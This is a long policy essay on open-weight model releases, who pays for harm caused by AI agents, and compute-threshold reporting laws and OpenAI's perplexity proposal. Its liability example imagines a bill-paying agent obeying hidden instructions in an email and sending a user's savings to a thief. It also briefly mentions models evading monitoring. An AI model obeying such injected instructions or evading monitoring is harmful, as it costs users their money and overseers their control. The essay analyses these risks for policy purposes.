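A long test can also be worse than a short one. Suppose each month of delay loses 1 unit of benefit, and a one-month test would catch half of the dangerous cases, avoiding 2.5 units of harm. The net gain would be 1.5 units. A six-month test would avoid 4 units of harm but lose 6 units of benefit, which is worse than releasing at once. Delay loses more benefit when models age quickly. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about 100 days after K3's, so a six-month test of K3 would have outlasted its time as Moonshot's best open model.

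Tests also block some safe models by mistake. If they blocked 10% of safe models, and each of those would have brought 20 units of benefit, the average loss would be 1.9 units. In the starting example, that would reduce the gain from waiting from 4 units to 2.1, before counting any harm from the delay itself.

Developers often point out that someone else will publish a similar model anyway. If there is a 75% chance that a rival will soon publish an equally dangerous one, waiting avoids only 1 unit of harm instead of 4. But users also lose less from the wait, since they would get a similar model from the rival, so a developer that discounts the harm for this reason ought to discount the benefits of release as well.

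Nobody has reliable numbers for this calculation, but it is still useful for identifying what people disagree about. Two people who both think a dangerous release is unlikely can reach opposite conclusions because one expects the harm to be a hundred times larger or trusts the tests less.

### The arguments for and against open weights

For people who depend on a model, one of the main benefits of open weights is that their release can't be reversed. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, customers in every country lost access because of a letter from one department. A hospital or ministry running a model on its own computers wouldn't lose access this way, and it wouldn't have to send private data to another company. The industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case for giving Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

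Open weights also reduce the power of the few companies that can afford to train leading models. K3's developer charged a third as much for access as Fable 5 cost, and rivals hosting the same weights can compete on price. This effect is limited because only organizations with a lot of hardware can run the largest models themselves. CFG adds that European countries that adopt Chinese models uncritically would replace one foreign dependency with another, though a downloaded model is harder to take away than access to a foreign service.

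Releasing weights also helps researchers, who can study what happens inside a model, repeat one another's experiments on the same system, and look for flaws that its developer missed or chose not to disclose. A closed developer can refuse access or change the model during a study. However, most open-weight developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can examine the finished model more easily than they can find out how training shaped it.

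Brookings published a stronger claim, that policies impeding open models would be the greatest single threat to American leadership in AI. This seems hard to establish, since the leading American companies got ahead with closed models. The industry letter's narrower claim, that American restrictions would send more users to Chinese models, is more convincing. If the United States alone stopped publishing open models, people could still download Chinese ones for harmful purposes.

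Supporters can also argue that released models are soon surpassed. If the best closed models are always months ahead, defenders with access to them should usually have better tools than attackers with open ones. A mistaken release would also matter less over time as people moved on to newer models.

A model with a dangerous capability remains dangerous after better models appear, because an attacker only needs one that is good enough for the task. If an old model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after everyone else has stopped using it.

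The long-term risk from releasing a model's weights depends on whether defenses improve. Suppose a published model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster in its first year. If the risk halves every year as defenders adapt, the total risk over all future years is about 2%. If it stays at 1% a year, the total reaches almost 10% after ten years and keeps growing. Hacking may be closer to the first case, because better models also help programmers find and fix flaws that an older model could exploit. Many computers go without updates for years, however. Biological weapons may be closer to the second case, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to develop and distribute than software updates do.

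Open weights also help hostile governments. NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, warned that countries could use American models to strengthen their militaries and intelligence services, but thought sharing weights could also improve cooperation with allies. Amodei worries most about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, and points out that this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights.

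The two sides therefore disagree less about most current models than about which capabilities should stop a release and who should decide. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment of each model. This fits the calculation above better than a general rule for or against publication, because the chance and size of harm vary widely between models. The proposal's weakness is that developers have commercial reasons to find their own models safe, and a mistaken decision to publish, unlike one to withhold, can't be corrected later.

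### Scoring the act and the norm

On the six questions, a single release scores very differently from the rules that permit it. These scores are for a widely used open model and for current policy in the two main countries.

| Question | One release | American norm | Chinese norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordination | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control | 2 | 1 | 0 |
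| Opposition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expiry | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 4 |

For a release, the recall score settles the matter by itself, and the other five only help describe how far the model has spread.

Both norms score 0 for recall because withdrawing permission to publish doesn't require recovering any files. Each government could also change its rule for all developers under its authority at once, so coordination scores 0. Reliance scores only 1 because a ban on future releases would leave companies with the models they already have. Opposition is real but divided, because security officials worry about misuse while other parts of the same governments promote open models.

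The two countries differ on the control score. China's ministries can revise their export catalog themselves. In the United States, the Commerce Department could perhaps restrict some releases through export rules, but a broad domestic restriction would probably need Congress, and developers could challenge it as a limit on speech. The American total of 5 is just high enough to predict that the norm will last. It may be an underestimate, because the six questions don't cover organized defenders, and this norm has hundreds.

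Changing the norm worldwide would be harder. If only the United States or only China restricted releases, developers in the other country could keep publishing weights, so at least these two governments would have to act together. They have some reason to, since China's draft controls and the American vetting plan both focus partly on hacking. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne, but neither is an agreement about weights.

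Even a norm that is easy to change can be changed too late, because policymakers can only practically restrict a capability before the first open release that has it. On the current lag, that release may come about half a year after the capability appears in a closed model. Just Security makes a related point about export controls, arguing that they may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once open releases have spread around the world.

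## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Courts and legislatures can always change a liability rule, whereas nobody can recall a published model. But the rule gets harder to change as people base contracts, prices and insurance policies on it. American banks began writing such contracts in the autumn of 2026, before Congress or the higher courts had decided who pays for an AI agent's mistakes.

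Since 24 November, Wells Fargo has treated any transaction by a customer's AI agent as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The change affects roughly 70 million digital customers, according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had already changed their terms. Citibank's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

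### One stolen account under three rules

Suppose Ana subscribes to an AI agent that pays her bills. One company developed the agent, and a budgeting app (the deployer) sells it under its own name. The agent opens an email containing hidden instructions, follows them, and sends Ana's $20,000 in savings to a thief whom nobody can trace.

Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. If one customer in 10,000 loses $20,000 this way each year, the expected loss is $2 per customer. Asking customers to confirm large transfers might prevent nearly all of these thefts. If the confirmation step costs $1 per customer, a developer that left it out was careless and has to pay. If it costs $3, leaving it out was reasonable and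 Ana bears the loss. A jury can also divide the blame. If it puts 60% on the developer, 10% on the app and 30% on Ana for giving the agent her password, she gets back $14,000.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. If the agent counts as defective, the developer pays Ana even if the confirmation step would have cost $3. The developer still has no financial reason to add the step, because paying $2 in claims is cheaper. But it can spread the loss by charging every customer about 17 cents more a month, and Ana keeps her savings. In practice the two rules often lead to more similar results, because many American states consider a design defective only if a reasonable alternative existed.

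An immunity stops the victim from suing the protected party. If it covers only the developer, Ana can still sue the app company, but she bears the loss if that company was careful or has gone bankrupt. The developer might add the $1 step to keep its customers' trust, though it no longer has a legal reason to.

Ana is both the user and the victim here. If her agent had emptied a stranger's account, the stranger could try to sue the developer, the app company and Ana. If the developer were immune and the app company bankrupt, Ana might be the only one left to sue, even though she had no way to find the flaw.

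The actual law is less favorable to Ana than these simple versions, because she lost only money. Most American states restrict negligence and product liability suits over purely financial losses and leave such losses to contract. Her contract probably won't help much, because software companies commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, or $240 for a $20 monthly subscription.

Ana may do better against her bank. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 usually limits a customer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if she reports it promptly. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if she gave her login to the person who made it, and it is unclear how this exception applies if she gave it to software, or if a thief then hijacked that software. The Act also voids contract terms that waive a customer's rights under it, so the banks' new terms may protect them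 less than they appear to. Citibank's term on hacked agents looks the most likely to be void. Lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. In December regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' terms on agents are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer told the agent to do. If banks had to refund every transfer that a customer blamed on an agent, some customers would lie about their instructions.

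### Europe's new rules on defective software

European countries have had strict product liability since a 1985 directive, which the EU replaced in 2024 (European Commission's *Liability for defective products*). The new directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, so Ana could sue both the developer and the app. Neither could use a contract to escape liability, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

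The directive covers injuries, psychological harm and the destruction of data that people don't use for work, but not lost money. If the agent had deleted Ana's family photographs, she could claim compensation for them. She would have to rely on payment law or her contracts to recover her stolen savings.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too hard for the victim to prove. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, as long as it controls the software. Free software supplied outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a paid product is liable for defects.

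Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and at least one was late. Januschewsky reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline has to sue under the old law, which was unclear about software.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to deal with negligence. It would have helped victims get evidence and prove that a company's fault had caused their harm, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by its withdrawal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that parties that normally vote together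 in the Parliament disagree about reviving the directive.

### American cases and bills

The first major American cases are about chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its messages, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are starting to apply product law to AI. But Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

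In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in them. They sued in August 2025 for product liability and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the teenager had broken its terms of use.

Developers have won cases too. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. It did so partly because the journalist who received the accusation did not believe it. In the best-known ruling on deployers, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

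Section 230 protects AI developers only if a model's output counts as information that someone else provided, which courts have not settled. The better argument seems to be that a model at least helps to create any new sentence it composes. A developer can respond that the model rearranges its training data at a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from other people's pages. Either way, Section 230 would matter little in Ana's case, because she is complaining about a payment, not about anything the agent published.

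Some states have barred one defense. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The agent's developer could not use this defense against Ana, but she would still have to prove her case.

Bills in Congress would shift the loss to different parties. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, announced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, among other grounds. A deployer could be liable for misusing or altering a system, but could ask a court for dismissal from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product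 Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a deployer broadly enough to include anyone who uses a system for their own purposes, so Ana would be one too.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers when licensed professionals use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its main design specifications and a model card, which summarizes what a model can do and where it fails (PYMNTS). If Ana's accountant had been running the agent, Ana could sue the accountant but not the developer.

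Several drafts from 2026 would impose new duties. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a duty for developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes this as a move toward product liability. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a narrower duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. They had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The narrower duty would be unlikely to help Ana, because her loss, though severe for her, is not a large-scale catastrophe.

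Two proposals from October respond to agents that break into other people's systems. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make operators and developers civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack someone (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, such as the stranger in the example, to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Like the bills on Section 230, these proposals will lapse unless this Congress passes them.

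The White House prefers existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks think liability under current law would work better. But the article also reports few precedents for dividing responsibility between a developer and a user. Relying on existing law therefore leaves most of the decisions to judges and, until they rule, to whoever writes the contracts.

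### How a liability rule hardens

Plaintiffs' lawyers can cite the *Garcia* ruling in other courts, although it doesn't bind any other judge. In 1974 the law professor Marc Galanter pointed out that companies facing many similar suits can influence which rulings exist by settling the cases they expect to lose and fighting the ones they expect to win. Over time, the precedents may come to favor them. Settling *Garcia* kept the question from reaching an appeals court, whatever the companies' reasons were.

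Insurers respond next. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. If a budgeting app's insurance policy includes such an exclusion, the company behind the app has to buy separate coverage, bear the risk itself, or ask the AI developer to promise to pay for any harm. Insurers that sell separate coverage can require activity logs or limits on transfers, and these conditions may become standard practice before any law requires them.

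Insurance probably entrenches a liability rule less than one might expect, because most business policies last a year. If courts decided in 2028 that apps must refund customers like Ana, insurers could raise their prices at the next renewal. Rulings that apply to past harm are an exception. Many liability policies cover harm that happened during the policy year, even if the victim sues decades later. Insurers can't raise the price of those old policies, so they have a strong reason to oppose retroactive changes.

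Contracts can spread a rule faster than courts do. Six large banks adopted similar terms on AI agents in a short time, and each adoption made the terms look more normal to the next bank, much as happened with 13 as the sign-up age. The terms also favor the banks' own products. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) notes that several of the banks are building AI assistants, which will look safer to customers who bear all the risk of using anyone else's. JPMorgan goes further and blocks outside agents that it catches using customers' logins (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*).

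Little depends on these terms for now, and a bank could rewrite them in weeks. That would change if banks set their fees, fraud budgets and product plans assuming that customers pay. Banks would then have a reason to resist changing the terms, and they are much better organized than people whose agents have made a mistake.

### A ten-year law that now runs to 2065

The Price-Anderson Act shows how far a government can go to limit an industry's liability. In 1957 American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because a bad accident could bankrupt them. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and barred claims beyond the combined $560 million, which was 8% of the estimated damage. The law was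 due to expire after ten years, when insurers were expected to know more about the risk.

Congress has kept extending the Act ever since. The main extensions ran to 1977, 1987, 2002, 2025 and 2065, and they tended to get longer. The latest, which adds 40 years, passed in March 2024 as part of a spending law, nearly two years before the old deadline.

Letting the Act expire was also a weaker threat than it seemed, because reactors that already had its protection would keep it and only new ones would go without. The Act did lapse for parts of 2002 to 2005, when hardly anyone was planning a new reactor. Opponents who blocked renewal would therefore not have exposed any existing plant to unlimited claims, but they would have angered everyone who hoped to build a new one.

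The cap on reactor owners' liability has survived for almost 70 years, but the terms around it have changed a great deal. In the 1960s Congress made operators give up most of their legal defenses after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. From 1975 it replaced the government's money with a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after an accident. About $16 billion is now available, compared with roughly $6.5 billion in today's money under the original cap. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, far below the limit. The law's history fits Freitas-Groff's tentative suggestion that legislators adjust negotiable policies more than they abolish them.

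Price-Anderson is an imperfect model for AI. The government licenses every reactor and knows who owns it, so it can make all the owners pay into one pool. The government has no list of the people who run AI agents, and anyone can run an open-weight model.

### Are immunities harder to remove than duties?

Pierson's point about organized beneficiaries suggests that an immunity is harder to reverse than a duty. The companies that an immunity protects know how much they save, while most of the people it will hurt don't yet know that they will be victims. If the law imposes a duty instead, the organized companies oppose it.

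Several American liability shields fit this pattern. Price-Anderson and Section 230 are still in force, as is a 2005 law that protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. Congress has also reduced existing liability, as in 1994, when it barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old after manufacturers had complained for years that liability was ruining them.

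But other immunities have disappeared. For much of the nineteenth century, a person injured by a carelessly made product could usually sue the manufacturer only if they had bought it directly from the manufacturer. In 1916 New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick over a collapsed wheel although he had bought the car from a dealer, and other states gradually followed. Most states once protected charities, including hospitals, from negligence suits, but judges removed most of that protection in the decades after 1940. Some duties have also lasted. Europe has had strict product liability for about 40 years, and the EU has just extended it to software.

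In these examples, whether a rule lasted seems to depend more on who made it than on whom it protected. Judges created the two immunities that fell and could remove them one state at a time, while Congress created the shields that lasted. These are a handful of famous cases, so the pattern could easily be weaker than it looks, but who controlled the rule was also the best predictor in the internet cases.

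### Protection first or liability first

Supporters of early protection argue that nobody can price the risk of a new technology, and that investors may stay away if one verdict could destroy a company. Their best example is light aircraft. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Liability, fuel prices and recessions all contributed to the decline, and liability relief came only after most of the industry had gone. A federal shield would also spare developers from following different liability rules in 50 states.

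The investment argument is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear power. Utilities hesitated to build reactors without a cap on their liability, whereas AI companies have raised enormous sums without any federal protection from liability. The argument may be stronger for small developers, who can't afford a long lawsuit even if they would win it. Congress could also make the rules uniform without granting immunity, by imposing the same duty nationwide, as the AI LEAD Act tries to do.

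One argument for early liability is that developers have more reason to prevent thefts if they have to pay for them. In the example, only the developer can add the $1 confirmation step. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose what they knew. Compensation matters in itself too, because the $20,000 may be everything Ana has, and a large developer can easily afford it.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a 0.1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most $500 million, a tenth as much. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), law professor Gabriel Weil argues for changes that would make companies liable for catastrophic risks as well. Weil earlier proposed punitive damages for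 smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that a developer would pay for the risk while it still had the money.

Another advantage of liability is that it is easier to reverse than immunity. If liability is too harsh, developers will notice quickly and lobby for relief, as aircraft makers did. If an immunity is too generous, the people with reason to complain are scattered, and a later repeal usually does nothing for those already hurt. Congress could also combine immunity with a compensation fund. Since 1986 it has shielded vaccine makers from most injury suits and paid victims from a tax on each dose. A similar charge of $2 a year per customer would cover losses like Ana's, though it would not by itself make any developer more careful.

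### Scoring court-made rules and shields

The table scores the rules American courts are now developing for AI, a hypothetical liability shield for developers a few years after Congress passes it with no end date, and the Price-Anderson Act as it stood in 2000.

| Question | Court-made rules | Statutory shield | Price-Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordination | 1 | 0 | 0 |
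| Reliance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposition | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expiry | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Court-made rules score 1 for coordination because each state's courts develop their own, so a national change needs many rulings or an act of Congress. They score 0 for control because a state's highest court can change its rule alone, and 0 for opposition because developers are well organized against liability. A liability shield scores 1 for opposition because trial lawyers would fight it but future victims would not.

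A one-point difference is too small to mean much by itself. The control scores are more informative, because none of the internet choices that lasted scored 0 on control. Price-Anderson's control score also correctly predicts that the law would last, whereas its total of 4 wrongly predicts that it would end. As with the ban on taxing internet access, the total is too low because the law had an end date, which Congress kept extending.

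## Computing thresholds and reporting duties

Reporting duties usually apply earlier than liability law, which applies after harm has occurred. Since 2023, lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds to decide which developers must report, because developers have to plan their training computation before training starts.

### Counting the operations

A common estimate of training computation, in FLOP, is

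6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then does about four more per parameter to calculate how the parameters should change, for a total of about six.

In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but below the American one of 10<sup>26</sup>.

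Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It would fall below both thresholds despite being more than twice Llama's size.

Training computation has been growing about 4.4-fold a year, according to the Longterm Wiki, which draws on Epoch AI's data. A developer that matched Llama 3.1's training computation in July 2024 and kept to this trend would have passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations about eight months later. At the same rate, a legislature that raised its threshold tenfold would face the same problem again in about 19 months.

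### How 10<sup>26</sup> outlived the order that introduced it

Biden's 2023 order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if they used mainly biological data such as DNA sequences. These figures were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order.

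By then, a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, had used the same number. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly analysis, a new state division would have set the computing threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting partly that smaller models could be just as dangerous. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the same computing threshold in the two bills that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

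California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She thought the original was too vague, and the amendments aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The number spread much as COPPA's age of 13 did. Legislators who copied it did not have to argue for a new one, and companies did not have to learn a second definition. The number could also return to federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress codify the California and New York laws, along with an Illinois bill.

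The EU made its own threshold easier to change. The European Commission can amend the 10<sup>25</sup> figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks but can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

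California's threshold is harder to amend. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the law's scope, according to a California Legislature analysis. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass any changes.

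### What developers must report, and to whom

Both state laws apply to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model above the threshold. California's law also covers developers that have started training one. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how New York's law differs from California's.

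| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Statement of ownership | None | Every two years, from large developers |
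| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In both states a frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, including details such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing these risks. Every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, though in California they can choose another reasonable schedule.

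SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company whose weights were stolen might have nothing to report until someone was hurt. The public will see even less, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries.

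In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

California has no official count of the companies SB 53 covers, because the law does not require them to register. New York should get a list of large developers from their ownership statements. The Longterm Wiki counts 12 organizations that have trained models above the lower, European threshold. In a 2025 forecast, Epoch AI expected about ten models above 10<sup>26</sup> by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

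Outsiders also struggle to check which models exceed a compute threshold. To find models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weaker models known to exceed that threshold. This is awkward because the main attraction of a compute threshold is that it can be applied without knowing what a model can do.

### Why the measure drifts

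As training budgets rise, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are unremarkable for their time. Epoch AI notes that better software meanwhile lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Earlier research estimated this gain at about threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, found somewhat faster progress. At a threefold annual gain, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026, below even the European threshold.

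Raising the computing threshold keeps the rules focused on the newest models, but it also exempts more of the other models that may be dangerous. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to monitor the newest models or every model with a dangerous capability. California chose the newest models in SB 53, which acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and leaves them to later legislation.

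Until about 2024, nearly all training computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers then shifted toward reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 counts this later training too. The simple formula no longer gives a good estimate of the total, because a model may generate many attempts for each one it learns from. Developers can add up their own usage, but outsiders have less information for estimating it.

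Neither state's threshold counts the computation used to run a model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of Llama's size needs about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and a hundred times as much for 100,000 tokens. The extra computation can greatly improve its answers to hard questions but adds nothing to its training total. This kind of use is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

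Distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates another gap. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the student can learn abilities that took its teacher far more computation. SB 53 does not mention the teacher's computation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some distilled models, but the final definition relies on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

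Computation is still a reasonable first filter because it excludes nearly all AI developers with little effort, and a company can tell in advance whether the rules will cover a planned model.

### Tests, revenue and spending

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do, as the federal vetting plan does for hacking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help, and the difference in their success shows how much the model adds. Such tests are slow, though, and testers may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. The tests also can only be run once a model exists, whereas under SB 53, the Department of Technology should favor definitions that developers can apply before training.

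A legislature could use computation to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which have further duties. SB 53 goes some way toward this by requiring large developers to define the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, but each company picks its own definitions.

Company size is easy to verify because revenue appears in audited accounts, and a revenue threshold doesn't become obsolete as algorithms improve. But revenue is a poor measure of risk, since a well-funded startup can train a powerful model before it has sold anything. Under California's SB 53, such a company would have to report safety incidents but not publish a safety framework.

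A spending threshold would cover that startup, but it would also become outdated. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A $1 billion threshold would have missed the company in 2023 and been far too low to single it out three years later.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

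Some developers want a unit other than computing power. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text after pretraining. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

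Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to at least 45%.

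One clear advantage of perplexity over FLOP is that the score improves when a developer finds a better pretraining algorithm, even if the amount of computation stays the same. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to computation alone for this reason.

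Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the data but objecting that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic rates their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is rated lower, at 137 against 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

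Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behavior. He would also track how capable models are after all training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable despite having infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The paper still supports the proposal because companies could improve a shared standard once it existed.

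Even honest scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 25%. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each 50%, its log-perplexity averages 0.69 per token, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that these differences would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Measuring per character would remove this problem.

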